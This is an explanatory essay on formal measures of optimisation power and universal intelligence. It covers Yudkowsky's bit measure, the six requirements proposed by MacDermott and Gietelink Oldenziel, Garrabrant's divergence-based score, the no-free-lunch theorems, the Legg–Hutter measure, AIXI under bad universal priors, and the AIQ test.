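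Yudkowsky had noticed the resemblance to entropy in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he described his measure as the negative entropy of a system relative to a preference ordering. Physical entropy in a closed system almost never falls, but entropy relative to a preference ordering can fall easily, as in his example of the switch and the photon of waste heat. Optimisation would seem futile to someone who cared about every stray photon as much as about the fate of the world.

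### Why averaging the bits fails

Armstrong tested the comparison with entropy on the eight equally likely states. Suppose a system has an even chance of reaching state 4, which scores 1 bit, or state 7, which scores 3. If the score worked like entropy, the mixture would score the average, 2 bits, plus 1 bit for the uncertainty about which state will occur. The total would be 3 bits, the same as for reaching state 7 with certainty. But an even chance of the best state or a worse one can't be as good as reaching the best state for certain, so uncertainty shouldn't add to the score.

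One option is to give the mixture the average score, 2 bits, which is also the score for reaching state 6 for certain. Armstrong imagined raising the utility of state 7 from 7 to ten trillion. The mixture is now far better than state 6, yet both still score 2 bits. Suppose the utility of state 6 also rises, to ten trillion minus one. State 6 is then far better than the mixture, but the scores still don't change.

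Averaging scores can rank two actions in the opposite order from expected utility, as an example from MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel shows. Three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action always produces the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3 and its score is log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits. Another action gives an even chance of the best and the worst outcomes. Its expected utility is 2, but its average score is higher, at about 0.79 bits, because the best outcome scores 1.58 bits and the worst scores 0.

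This happens because averaging the bits treats them as utilities. In bits, the three outcomes are worth 0, 0.58 and 1.58, so the step from middle to best counts 1.7 times as much as the step from worst to middle. By the agent's utilities, it should count only a third as much. The bits depend on how rare the outcomes are and how the agent ranks them, neither of which determines how much their utilities differ.

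Counting plans instead of outcomes, as Yudkowsky suggested, ranks the two actions correctly. If the possible plans are all the gambles over the three outcomes, weighted equally, a quarter of them have an expected utility of at least 3 and two thirds have at least 2. The sure middle outcome therefore scores 2 bits and the gamble 0.58. But this method brings back the infinite score that Armstrong found for reaching the best state with certainty, and someone still has to decide how much weight each gamble gets. Armstrong thought that listing gambles as separate outcomes fits badly with Bayesian thinking, in which a gamble only expresses uncertainty about which outcome will happen.

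### Six requirements

The measure that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted has three inputs: the default distribution (their baseline), the distribution that results from an action, and the agent's utility function. They assumed a finite number of outcomes and set six formal requirements:

1. **Continuity.** A tiny change in any input changes the score only slightly.
2. **Scaling.** Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
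3. **Shifting.** Adding the same number to all the utilities doesn't change the score.
4. **Zero.** An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
5. **Monotonicity.** An action with a higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. **Linearity.** If a coin toss decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, and the same holds for other odds.

The scaling and shifting requirements exist because the unit and zero point of a utility function are conventions. Together, the zero and monotonicity requirements give improvements positive scores and deteriorations negative ones. Linearity lets each outcome have its own score, as each event in Shannon's theory has its own information content.

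They also had an informal seventh requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". A measure would be weird if adding an impossible outcome to the list could change its value a lot. To be interesting, it should do more than repeat expected utility under another name. It should lead to insights that are hard to reach directly from utility functions, as Shannon's information did for probability.

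The six formal requirements contradict each other unless they exclude agents that are indifferent between all outcomes, an exception that *Optimisation Measures* doesn't make. An indifferent agent's expected utility never changes, so all its actions must score zero. But any agent becomes indifferent in the limit as its utilities shrink towards zero. The scaling requirement keeps the score constant as they shrink, and the continuity requirement means it can't jump at the limit. Every action by every agent would then have to score zero, which contradicts monotonicity.

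### What the requirements imply

The proof starts from linearity. Every distribution is a mixture of sure outcomes, so an action's score must be the average of f(x), the score for bringing about outcome x for certain. Monotonicity then requires averages of f to rank all distributions in the same order as averages of the utility function u. By the uniqueness theorem for utility functions, f can differ from u only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. The zero requirement fixes the constant, because f has to average zero under the default distribution. The result is

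OP = [E_a(u) − E_p(u)] / s(p, u)

Here E_a(u) is the expected utility after the action, E_p(u) is the expected utility by default, and s is a positive number that serves as the unit. The scaling and shifting requirements mean that s must double when all utilities double and stay the same when they all shift by the same amount. Continuity requires s to change without jumps. Conversely, any s that behaves this way gives a measure that meets all six requirements.

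For a given goal and default, this determines the score except for its unit. If one action raises expected utility by 6 and another by 2, the first must score three times as much. This rules out the logarithm in Yudkowsky's formula, and anything else that weights later gains differently from earlier ones.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel called their result "moderately strong evidence" that a measure with the six formal properties will fail the informal one. It doesn't rule out every such measure, since there are infinitely many possible units, and they left open that some subtle choice of unit might give an interesting measure. The result also covers only measures with their three inputs, so a measure that includes running time or the search method could behave differently.

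The choice of unit matters most when the agents have different goals. Suppose Anna is trying to sell her house and Ben to pass an exam. Each gets a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Anna's efforts raise her chance from 25 to 62.5 per cent, and Ben's raise his from 50 to 87.5 per cent, so both gain 0.375 in expected utility. Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested several ways to choose a unit, including the three in this table.

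| Unit | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the best and worst utilities | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard deviation of utility by default | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Difference between the best utility and the default expected utility | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Anna and Ben tie with the first unit, Anna wins with the second and Ben wins with the third. All three units meet the six requirements except where a unit equals zero, so we can't use the requirements to choose between them. Some goals also lack a best or worst outcome. For example, if a forecaster's utility is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the utility has no lower limit, and the unit in the first row would be infinite.

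MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought the most interesting next step was to study sequences of optimisation. One possible requirement is that the score for going from a first distribution to a third equals the sum of the scores for the two stages. The unit must then be the same at every stage, so it can't depend on the default. This rules out the standard deviation and the distance to the best utility, but allows the difference between the best and worst utilities.

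Another possible requirement copies Shannon's rule that the information in two independent events adds up. If an agent faces two independent problems and its total utility is the sum of its utilities on each, its total score would have to be the sum of its two scores. No measure that meets the other six requirements can also meet this one. If the agent starts to care twice as much about one problem, the scaling requirement leaves its score on that problem unchanged. But gains on that problem now add twice as much to the total utility, so they would also have to add twice as much to the total score.

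### What each proposal gives up

Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the possible outcomes, meets the scaling, shifting and linearity requirements but fails the other three. The example with utilities 0, 3 and 4 shows that it isn't monotonic. It also isn't continuous. In the eight-state example, reaching state 6 scores 2 bits if state 5 has even slightly lower utility, but 1.42 bits if the two are equal. Finally, the measure gives doing nothing a positive score whenever the default can lead to outcomes of different rank.

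Subtracting the default's average score doesn't solve this. In the three-outcome example, the default averages 0.72 bits and has an expected utility of 2.33. After the subtraction, the sure middle outcome scores −0.14 even though it improves on the default, and the gamble scores +0.07 even though it is worse.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to repair Yudkowsky's measure by weighting outcomes by utility. It measures each outcome's utility from the worst outcome, then calculates what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The weighting was meant to give the second-best of three outcomes a higher score when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. But the worst outcome adds nothing to the total, so the top two always account for all of it, and the second-best always scores zero bits.

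They rejected this version for a different reason. Its score depends on the utility of the worst outcome, even if that outcome is impossible. They say that adding an imaginary, terrible outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but it actually turns the score back into Yudkowsky's. If the imaginary outcome has a utility of minus a million, the three real outcomes are all about a million above it, so the differences between their utilities hardly matter and only their probabilities count. The best outcome's score rises from 0.81 to 1.58 bits. The dependence on the worst outcome is still a serious flaw, since an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score.

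Altair had tried rates of change in *Mathematical measures of optimization power*. He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling. He also wanted a constant positive score to mean exponential growth, because he thought optimisation processes naturally improve themselves and get better and better returns. His tentative answer was to divide the rate of change of expected utility by its absolute value. For a single action, this becomes

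[E_a(u) − E_p(u)] / |E_p(u)|

An action that raises expected utility from 10 to 20 scores 1. Adding 90 to every utility changes none of the agent's choices, but the same action now raises expected utility from 100 to 110 and scores only 0.1. The formula therefore fails the shifting requirement. It is also undefined when the default expected utility is zero.

Altair defended a natural zero point for utility, arguing that nobody would say stubbing a toe is worth 1,000,000 units and getting a car 1,002,000. He suggested that zero utility might correspond to having no resources, since a process with none can't do anything. But this ties the scale to resources, and an agent could have a goal that it achieves by using up all its resources. One commenter preferred the plain rate of change and questioned the wish for exponential growth, arguing that if utility grows exponentially, that should be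 because the optimisation power is itself growing.

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) links utility to information theory without needing a natural zero. An efficient code gives likelier outcomes shorter labels, with −log₂ q bits for an outcome of probability q. Wentworth turns a utility function into a code by pretending that better outcomes are more likely. In the simplest version, each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's pretended probability. Utilities of 0, 3 and 4 then give weights of 1, 8 and 16, probabilities of 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25, and labels of 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits.

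An agent that maximises expected utility then also minimises the average length of the label for the outcome. The better action, taking the sure middle outcome, needs a label of 1.64 bits, while the gamble needs 2.64 bits on average. The difference is 1 bit because the expected utilities differ by 1. If all the utilities double, the difference becomes 2 bits, although the agent's preferences haven't changed.

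Wentworth pointed out that each utility function corresponds to a whole family of codes, one for each scale. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that his result is correct but doesn't give a useful measure in bits, because the number of extra bits is just the number of extra units of utility. His result meets every requirement except scaling when used to measure how many bits an action saves compared with the default.

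Utility also has an arbitrary scale in research that derives it from probability. *A conversion between utility and information* (2009) and its follow-up, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), require that utilities be real numbers, that gains add up, and that a decision-maker give more probability to more desirable events. Under these conditions, a gain in utility must equal α log P, where P is the probability and α is an arbitrary positive conversion factor.

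Setting α to 1 for everyone would provide a common unit. If someone chose tea eight times as often as coffee, the difference in utility would be 3 bits. But a person who makes fewer mistakes would appear to care more, and one who always chooses tea would appear to care infinitely more about tea than coffee. The unit would mix how strong a preference is with how reliably someone acts on it. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that real systems choose in roughly this way, which would make the scale of their utilities meaningful. The reader was asked in reply how anyone would find that scale.

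### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant's proposal keeps the first five requirements and drops linearity. It first measures disturbance, which is how much an action changes the probabilities, regardless of anyone's goal. The score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as high an expected utility as the action did. An agent that changes a lot without improving much therefore scores low, because a much smaller disturbance would have achieved the same improvement.

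MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measured disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) is the average evidence, in bits, that one outcome drawn from p gives for p over q. Garrabrant's score is the smallest value of D(p‖q), where p is the default distribution and q can be any distribution at least as good as the one the agent achieved.

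Suppose there are only two outcomes, and an agent raises the probability of the good one from 1/4 to 1/2. The closest distribution that is at least as good is the achieved one, so the score is

¼ log₂ (¼ / ½) + ¾ log₂ (¾ / ½) ≈ −0.25 + 0.44 = 0.19 bits

Yudkowsky's measure gives 2 bits for the good outcome and 0 for the bad one, so the agent, which gets the good outcome half the time, averages 1 bit. But doing nothing would average 0.5 bits, because the good outcome happens a quarter of the time anyway. Garrabrant's measure gives zero for doing nothing.

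Once there are three outcomes, an action can disturb their probabilities more than its expected utility requires. In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the action that always produces the middle outcome makes the other two impossible, which is an infinite disturbance. The smallest disturbance that gives an expected utility of 3 changes the probabilities to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Its size is 0.14 bits, which is the action's score. For actions that lower expected utility, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel subtract the smallest disturbance that would restore the default expected utility.

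This table compares the proposals on the three-outcome example. Wentworth's and Altair's rows show the gain over the default.

| Measure | Sure middle outcome | Even gamble on best and worst | Requirements it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 0.58 | 0.79 | Continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Weighted by utility | 0 | 0.40 | Continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Altair | 0.29 | −0.14 | Shifting |
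| Wentworth | 0.67 | −0.33 | Scaling |
| Garrabrant | 0.14 | −0.02 | Linearity |

Without linearity, single outcomes have no scores of their own. Suppose the agent in the two-outcome example tosses a coin and acts only if it lands heads. The probability of the good outcome is then 3/8, and the score is 0.05 bits, about half of the 0.09 that averaging would give. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare the lack of single-outcome scores to having a notion of entropy without a notion of information. Yudkowsky's measure can be calculated from a single observed outcome, but this score can't because it depends on all the probabilities.

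Scores don't add up across stages either. Raising the probability of the good outcome from 1/4 to 1/2 scores 0.19 bits, and raising it from 1/2 to 3/4 scores 0.21. Going from 1/4 to 3/4 in one stage scores 0.79, about twice the sum. Making the good outcome certain always scores infinity, even if it was already very likely. Swapping p and q in the formula would avoid the infinite score. A guaranteed success would then score 2 bits in the two-outcome example, the same as in Yudkowsky's measure.

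Garrabrant's measure doesn't need a unit of utility, because it uses the utility function only to rank distributions. But comparing goals with it requires choosing a measure of disturbance instead, and this choice can also change who comes first. Anna, who raised her chance of selling her house from 25 to 62.5 per cent, scores 0.42 bits on Garrabrant's measure, and Ben, who raised his chance of passing from 50 to 87.5 per cent, scores 0.60. If disturbance were the amount of probability that an action moves, they would tie at 0.375. Yudkowsky's measure puts Anna ahead, with 1.25 bits to Ben's 0.88.

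### Does optimisation need utilities at all?

Altair later rejected basing the measure on utility. In his 2023 *Draft introduction to optimization*, he requires only an ordering of states, which he says is "emphatically not a utility function". Agents need utilities to choose between gambles, but a ball rolling into a crater makes no choices, and natural selection just produces random mutations, some of which die out. Altair counts both processes as optimisation and treats agents as a special case.

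He measures how far a system has moved by subtracting its earlier score from its later one, so the scores add up across stages. In the eight-state example, going from state 4 to state 6 is worth 1 bit, and going back is worth −1. Some systems move up the ordering anyway, so a companion post, *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, also subtracts the average change over a set of starting states.

If Altair is right, the zero and monotonicity requirements were a mistake, because they refer to expected utility. One reply to him granted that Yudkowsky's definition would then look less deficient. But *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, the critique that compared a gambler with a steadier agent, argues that most interesting environments are uncertain in practice, so comparing agents usually means averaging the bits. Altair can avoid averaging if he scores only the state a system actually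 reaches, and he has been working with deterministic systems, which have only one such state. His measure can then be used to score the result of a risky action, but not to decide whether the action was a good idea.

Utility functions may already be the right concept, a doubt MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel raised about their own project. Shannon had to derive a measure of information from probabilities, but a utility function already measures how well things are going by the agent's standards. They also worried that copying Shannon put form over substance, and that a search guided by clear uses might get further.

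If utility is all there is to measure, different goals may have no common scale. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two copies of the same program, one given an easy task and the other an almost impossible one. They could deserve equal scores because they are the same program, or the first could deserve a higher score because it reaches its goal. The reader concluded that one should only compare agents with the same utility function. The reply was that the program with the easy task probably does have more optimisation power, and that although such comparisons can be unfair, this is no reason to give up on a measure that doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of a single goal's utility scale.

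### Difficulty and desirability

Some of the disagreement may come from expecting one number to measure both how good an outcome is and how hard it is to achieve. A reader objected to the zero and monotonicity requirements with the example of someone who wants to maximise their income and can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so monotonicity gives it a higher score, although the robbery might be much harder to pull off.

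A reply defended the requirement by arguing that we may only want to credit useful optimisation. If robbing people neither pays well nor gives you pleasure, your ability to do it isn't very impressive. The reply added that a good result is some evidence that the person had many options, because people look for good results. A difficult result is weaker evidence, since people don't usually look for difficulty.

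Rarity doesn't measure difficulty reliably either, as a critic of Wentworth showed. Typing 100 digits of your choice picks one of 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or 332 bits. If your net worth could be any whole number of dollars up to a trillion, making it exactly a trillion scores only 40 bits. The critic also imagined ten identical heavy rocks and a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes. Whether the goal is to fill the bottom row or the top row, the result is one of about 17 trillion arrangements, or 44 bits, but filling the top row takes much more lifting.

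Wentworth answered that lifting uses energy, which is limited and has other uses. If the description included the rest of the world, it would show the loss of that energy. The critic doubted that this would work consistently. Energy in a charged battery has few possible arrangements. Once used, it usually becomes waste heat, which has vastly more arrangements, whether the energy turned one huge die or arranged a thousand small ones. Turning the one die and arranging the thousand could take the same energy but have very different scores in bits.

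One could instead report two numbers, the gain in expected utility and the difficulty of achieving it. Alpcan and colleagues define difficulty as the length of the best program plus the logarithm of its running time. Once someone chooses a universal machine, this measure has the same unit for every goal, so two people with different goals could compare the difficulty of their problems if the problems fit the definition. They would still need to agree on a unit of utility to compare their gains.

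## Can averaging over many problems give a measure of general capability?

Deep Blue played chess superbly but could do nothing else. To measure general capability, one could test each system on many problems and average its scores. This requires deciding how much each problem counts. Counting every possible problem equally is the most even-handed choice, but it gives every system the same average score.

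### When every problem counts equally

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered problems with a finite number of candidates, each of which has one of a finite number of values. A search method learns about a problem only by testing candidates and seeing their values, and it never tests the same candidate twice. Its performance depends only on the values it has found, so running time doesn't count. Under these conditions, any two methods a and b satisfy

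Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where the sums run over every possible problem f, m is the number of tests so far, and d is any sequence of m values. If all problems count equally, every method is therefore equally likely to find any given sequence of values, and all methods have the same average performance.

Suppose three boxes stand in a row, and each contains either one coin or nothing. A searcher can open two boxes and keep what is inside. Two searchers, the climber and the contrarian, both open the left box first. If it contains a coin, the climber opens the middle box next, and otherwise the right box. The contrarian opens the right box after finding a coin and the middle box after finding nothing.

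| Coins in left, middle, right | Climber's coins | Contrarian's coins |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The climber and the contrarian each win twice. They have to tie because the first box carries no information about the others. For every row with a coin in the middle box, another row is identical except that the middle box is empty. The same is true of the right box, so it makes no difference which one a searcher opens next.

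If neighbouring boxes tended to match, the climber would do better than the contrarian. Removing the two rows where the contents alternate leaves the climber with 7 coins and the contrarian with 5. But without such a tendency, even a method designed to fail does as well on average as any other. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the example of searching for low values. Over all problems, the wins and losses of a method that always moves downhill against one that always moves uphill balance out when weighted by size.

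The tie doesn't require all problems to be equally likely. The exact condition, given by Igel and Toussaint in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, is that shuffling a problem's values among its candidates never changes the problem's probability. In the example, the three rows with one coin must be equally likely, and so must the three rows with two coins. If we keep only the one-coin rows, the searchers still tie, with 2 coins each.

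Few sets of problems meet this condition. The eight rows can form 255 non-empty sets, and only 15 of them stay the same under shuffling. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the classes of problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet the condition. Shuffling usually destroys structure such as hills.

Wolpert warns against dismissing the theorem as irrelevant to the real world. Showing that real problems aren't equally likely does not show which method suits them. He proved that the methods also tie when the average runs over all possible weightings of the problems instead of over the problems themselves. Anyone who says that one method is better in general therefore has to argue for particular weights.

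Scientists already rely on such weightings of problems without stating them. They often choose between learning algorithms by testing each on data it hasn't seen and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert imagines a scientist who keeps the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as those who keep the best. Nearly everyone would still prefer the usual procedure, and Wolpert thinks this preference must correspond to some weighting of problems, although that weighting is hard to write down.

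### Weighting problems by simplicity

Legg and Hutter proposed the best-known weights. They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer can simulate, including those that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ. K(μ) is the environment's description complexity, so the weights are those of the universal prior. The formula has no separate term for the goal because each environment determines what it rewards.

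Adding up rewards requires deciding how much the future counts. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 per step, and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the explorer has 36 points and the other agent has about 90, but after 1,000 steps the explorer is ahead. To avoid choosing when to stop counting, Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment has its own balance between early and late rewards.

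Specialists score poorly on this measure. If the shortest description of chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect chess would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to Deep Blue's score. A simple agent that records which actions have been rewarded would score higher, because it can exploit basic patterns in many environments. Remembering more of the past and planning ahead would each raise its score further. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then earn a larger one by sliding down. An agent that considers only the next reward will always choose to rest, even though climbing and sliding earns about five times as much as resting for two steps.

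AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It considers all computable environments that fit what it has seen so far, weights them by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because description complexity isn't computable.

Legg and Hutter argue that a test of intelligence should reward people for preferring simple explanations, even if this sometimes leads to failure. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". He hands over the note after every "yes" and pockets it after every "no". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will be saying "yes" every time, unaware that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to that note. A player who hadn't spotted the pattern might survive, but only by luck. Averaging over environments,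 with more weight on the simple ones, keeps such luck from deciding the score.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The reasoning behind Occam's razor also supports only a general preference for simplicity, and halving the weight for each additional bit is one of many ways to express that preference.

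Legg and Hutter argue that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight all problems equally. Wolpert agrees that weights based on short programs can favour some methods over others, but he says this assumes a particular set of weights rather than refuting the theorem. Both points are correct, and the disagreement is about whether the assumption is a good one.

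The advantage from these weights can also be small. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, applied them to the search for the highest value of an unknown function. They proved that some methods do better than others once the search space is large enough, but that with every method the expected number of tests still grows in proportion to the size of the space.

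The reason is that some simple problems are hard. Suppose one of a million boxes contains a coin. Describing this problem takes only a fixed amount of information plus about 20 bits for the coin's position. Yet opening an empty box gives no clue about which other box has the coin, so if all positions are equally likely, any method needs about 500,000 tests on average. The universal prior gives problems of this kind at least a fixed share of the weight, however many boxes there are. Everitt and colleagues note that this share may be tiny, so the result may hardly matter in practice, but they conclude that simplicity alone doesn't determine how hard a problem is to optimise.

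### One bit can reverse a ranking

Description complexity depends on the choice of universal machine, so the weights do too. Suppose there are only three environments, in which an agent presses a left or right button at each step. The first rewards repeating the last press, and the second rewards switching buttons. The third rewards pressing the button next to a light that comes on at random on the left or right. A stubborn agent always presses left. A learner works out the rule in each environment but loses some reward while doing so.

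| Environment | Stubborn agent's reward | Learner's reward | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 1 | 0.7 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Switch | 0 | 0.7 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Follow the light | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

With machine A's weights, the learner scores 0.61 and the stubborn agent 0.56. On machine B, the program for the switching environment is one bit longer, so the learner's score falls to 0.53. The stubborn agent still scores 0.56 and now ranks above the learner.

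Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines are simple. But the theorem that limits the effect still allows large changes. If each machine can simulate the other using a program of at most c bits, any weight can change by a factor of up to 2ᶜ. An agent is certain to keep its lead only if its score is more than 4ᶜ times the other agent's, which is about a million times when c is just 10.

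*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) found a similar problem for systems that learn to predict by training on data from a universal prior. The guarantees about their average accuracy keep the same form when the machine changes, but the constants grow exponentially with the length of the imitating program, so they may be large.

### An ideal agent that never explores

AIXI uses a universal machine to form its expectations, so a bad choice of machine affects its behaviour as well as its score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed two kinds of machine that make AIXI behave absurdly. In their version of the measure, an environment can give unlimited total reward, but later rewards count for less.

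One construction applies to an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps, say 1,000. It uses a machine on which every program must start with 1,000 extra bits, one for each step, that determine whether the environment swaps the agent's left and right buttons at that step. All combinations of these bits have equal weight, so pressing left is always as good as pressing right. AIXI therefore has no reason to prefer any action. Every policy gets the same score, as in the no-free-lunch theorem, even though every computable environment still has some weight.

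The other construction starts with any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. It gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no more reward once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter call this permanent loss of reward "hell" and the weighting a dogmatic prior.

Suppose the ordinary universal prior gets only 1 per cent as much weight as the threatening environment. AIXI then assigns a probability of about 99 per cent to deviation leading to hell, so its expected reward from deviating is less than 0.01, on a scale where the maximum is 1. AIXI follows the prescribed policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. It never learns whether the threat is real, because following the policy produces the same observations either way.

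For example, AIXI could face a sequence of random-looking bits that follow a rule, with a point for each correct prediction. If the dogmatic policy gets every third bit right and the others wrong, AIXI will copy it and do worse than random guessing. The exception is an AIXI that cares only about the next reward, since threats about the future can't influence it.

Pure prediction is more robust, because a bad machine can add only a fixed number of errors on a computable sequence. The predictor sees the same sequence whatever it expects. An agent's actions determine what it sees, so a bad starting belief can prevent it from ever collecting the evidence against that belief.

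Leike and Hutter call the swapping machine unnatural because even its shortest programs are longer than the agent's lifetime. The dogmatic machine is harder to dismiss. With the 1 per cent used above, it can imitate the original machine using a program of only 7 bits. For the original machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the program must describe the original machine and the policy, but a policy such as doing nothing is easy to describe. Requiring that machines can imitate each other with short programs may therefore not exclude every bad machine.

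### What "subjective" means here

With these constructions, AIXI can score close to the minimum if it uses a dogmatic machine and the intelligence measure is based on another machine. Even if AIXI stays the same, choosing a different machine for the measure can give it almost the lowest possible score. And for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine for the measure that gives the policy almost the highest score.

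A single environment is enough to give AIXI a low score. Suppose the environment gives no reward forever after AIXI's first move, and full reward forever after any other first move. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI and every agent that makes the same first move will score at most 0.001, while all other agents will score at least 0.999. An agent's score then depends almost entirely on its first move.

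This is why Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective". Once someone has fixed the machine, each agent's score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the definition doesn't specify which machine to use, and the choice can put almost any agent near the top.

One way to avoid choosing weights would be to use the same partial ordering as for search programs, with environments in place of time budgets. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, so Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal gives no reason to prefer it to other policies.

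For any two different policies, Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which the first does better than the second. For example, a chess program and a policy of doing nothing must choose different actions at some point. The environment leads both to that point, then gives full reward forever to an agent that does nothing and none to an agent that does anything else. The chess program does worse there, so it can't rank above doing nothing. The environment is computable, so it belongs to Legg and Hutter's set. Across all computable environments, the partial ordering therefore puts no policy above any other, and only weighting the environments can produce a ranking.

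Leike and Hutter also showed that a computable agent can come as close as we like to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's early moves in a huge table, because later rewards hardly count. Legg and Hutter had already accepted this kind of result, since they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a huge table.

### The search for a natural machine

A natural machine would solve the problem, if anyone could identify one. Markus Müller tried to find one by imagining a random walk between machines, in which a step from one machine to another is more likely if the first can imitate the second using a short program. Machines that are easy to imitate would be visited more often, and each machine's share of visits could have served as its objective weight. But Müller found that the shares never settle into a stable distribution. One could instead require that a machine and some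 reference machine can imitate each other using short programs, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone then has to choose the reference machine.

More recent work mostly treats the machine as a convention. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) assumes a fixed reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone could agree on a minimal one as a "Schelling point", a choice people converge on because they expect others to make it. People could still write programs in their preferred languages, though each program would have to include an interpreter. If the agreed machine keeps certain constants small, the exact choice matters little for the paper's results, which concern prediction. Agreement would also make intelligence scores comparable, but it wouldn't show that the top-scoring agent should rank first.

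*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) partly answers the question of what makes a machine natural. If some class of machines is especially suitable for learning from data, that class can't allow arbitrary weights. This narrows the search for a natural machine but doesn't identify one.

Another defence is to restrict the environments. Leike and Hutter's bad examples work because one wrong move can ruin everything. Their results don't apply to environments in which the agent sees the full state and can always recover from its mistakes. There, an agent that starts with any of these priors and looks further and further ahead will eventually act almost optimally, so the choice of weights matters less in the long run. But all such agents then end up doing about equally well, so a ranking has to depend on how quickly they learn, and the weights matter again. Real environments also allow mistakes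 that an agent can't recover from.

Leike and Hutter considered one further standard that doesn't depend on the machine. An agent meets it if its average shortfall from the best it could still achieve shrinks to zero in every computable environment. AIXI fails this test, but an agent with an added tendency to explore can pass. However, an agent can also pass by falling into a trap where no agent could earn much, because it is then doing as well as it still can. Passing also requires so much exploration that the agent has to try actions it believes are very likely to be disastrous.

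### Tests that people can run

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated environments by writing random programs in BF, a programming language with eight basic symbols. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so the sampling gives them more weight. The test runs each agent in thousands of these environments and averages its rewards, which range from −100 to +100 per step. Each environment is paired with a copy whose rewards have the opposite sign, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

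With 100,000 steps per environment, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness had expected. An agent that only tracked the average reward for each button did better than a random agent. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, did better still, and an approximation of AIXI came first. In shorter runs, the approximation of AIXI no longer came first because it learned slowly, while the order of the others stayed the same. AIQ therefore still depends on how many steps the agents get.

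Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols, the order of the outputs and the computing limit, and the results stayed qualitatively the same. This is encouraging, but all these variants are very similar to a single machine. Legg and Veness called dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure and acknowledged that they had only one data point. They expected a machine based on the programming language Lisp to favour agents that are good with lists, and one based on Prolog to favour those good at logical rules.

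A test by other researchers shows how much the choice of environments can matter. In environments with three to nine randomly connected states, people did no better than a simple form of Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspected that people did poorly because the patterns were random, which suits algorithms.

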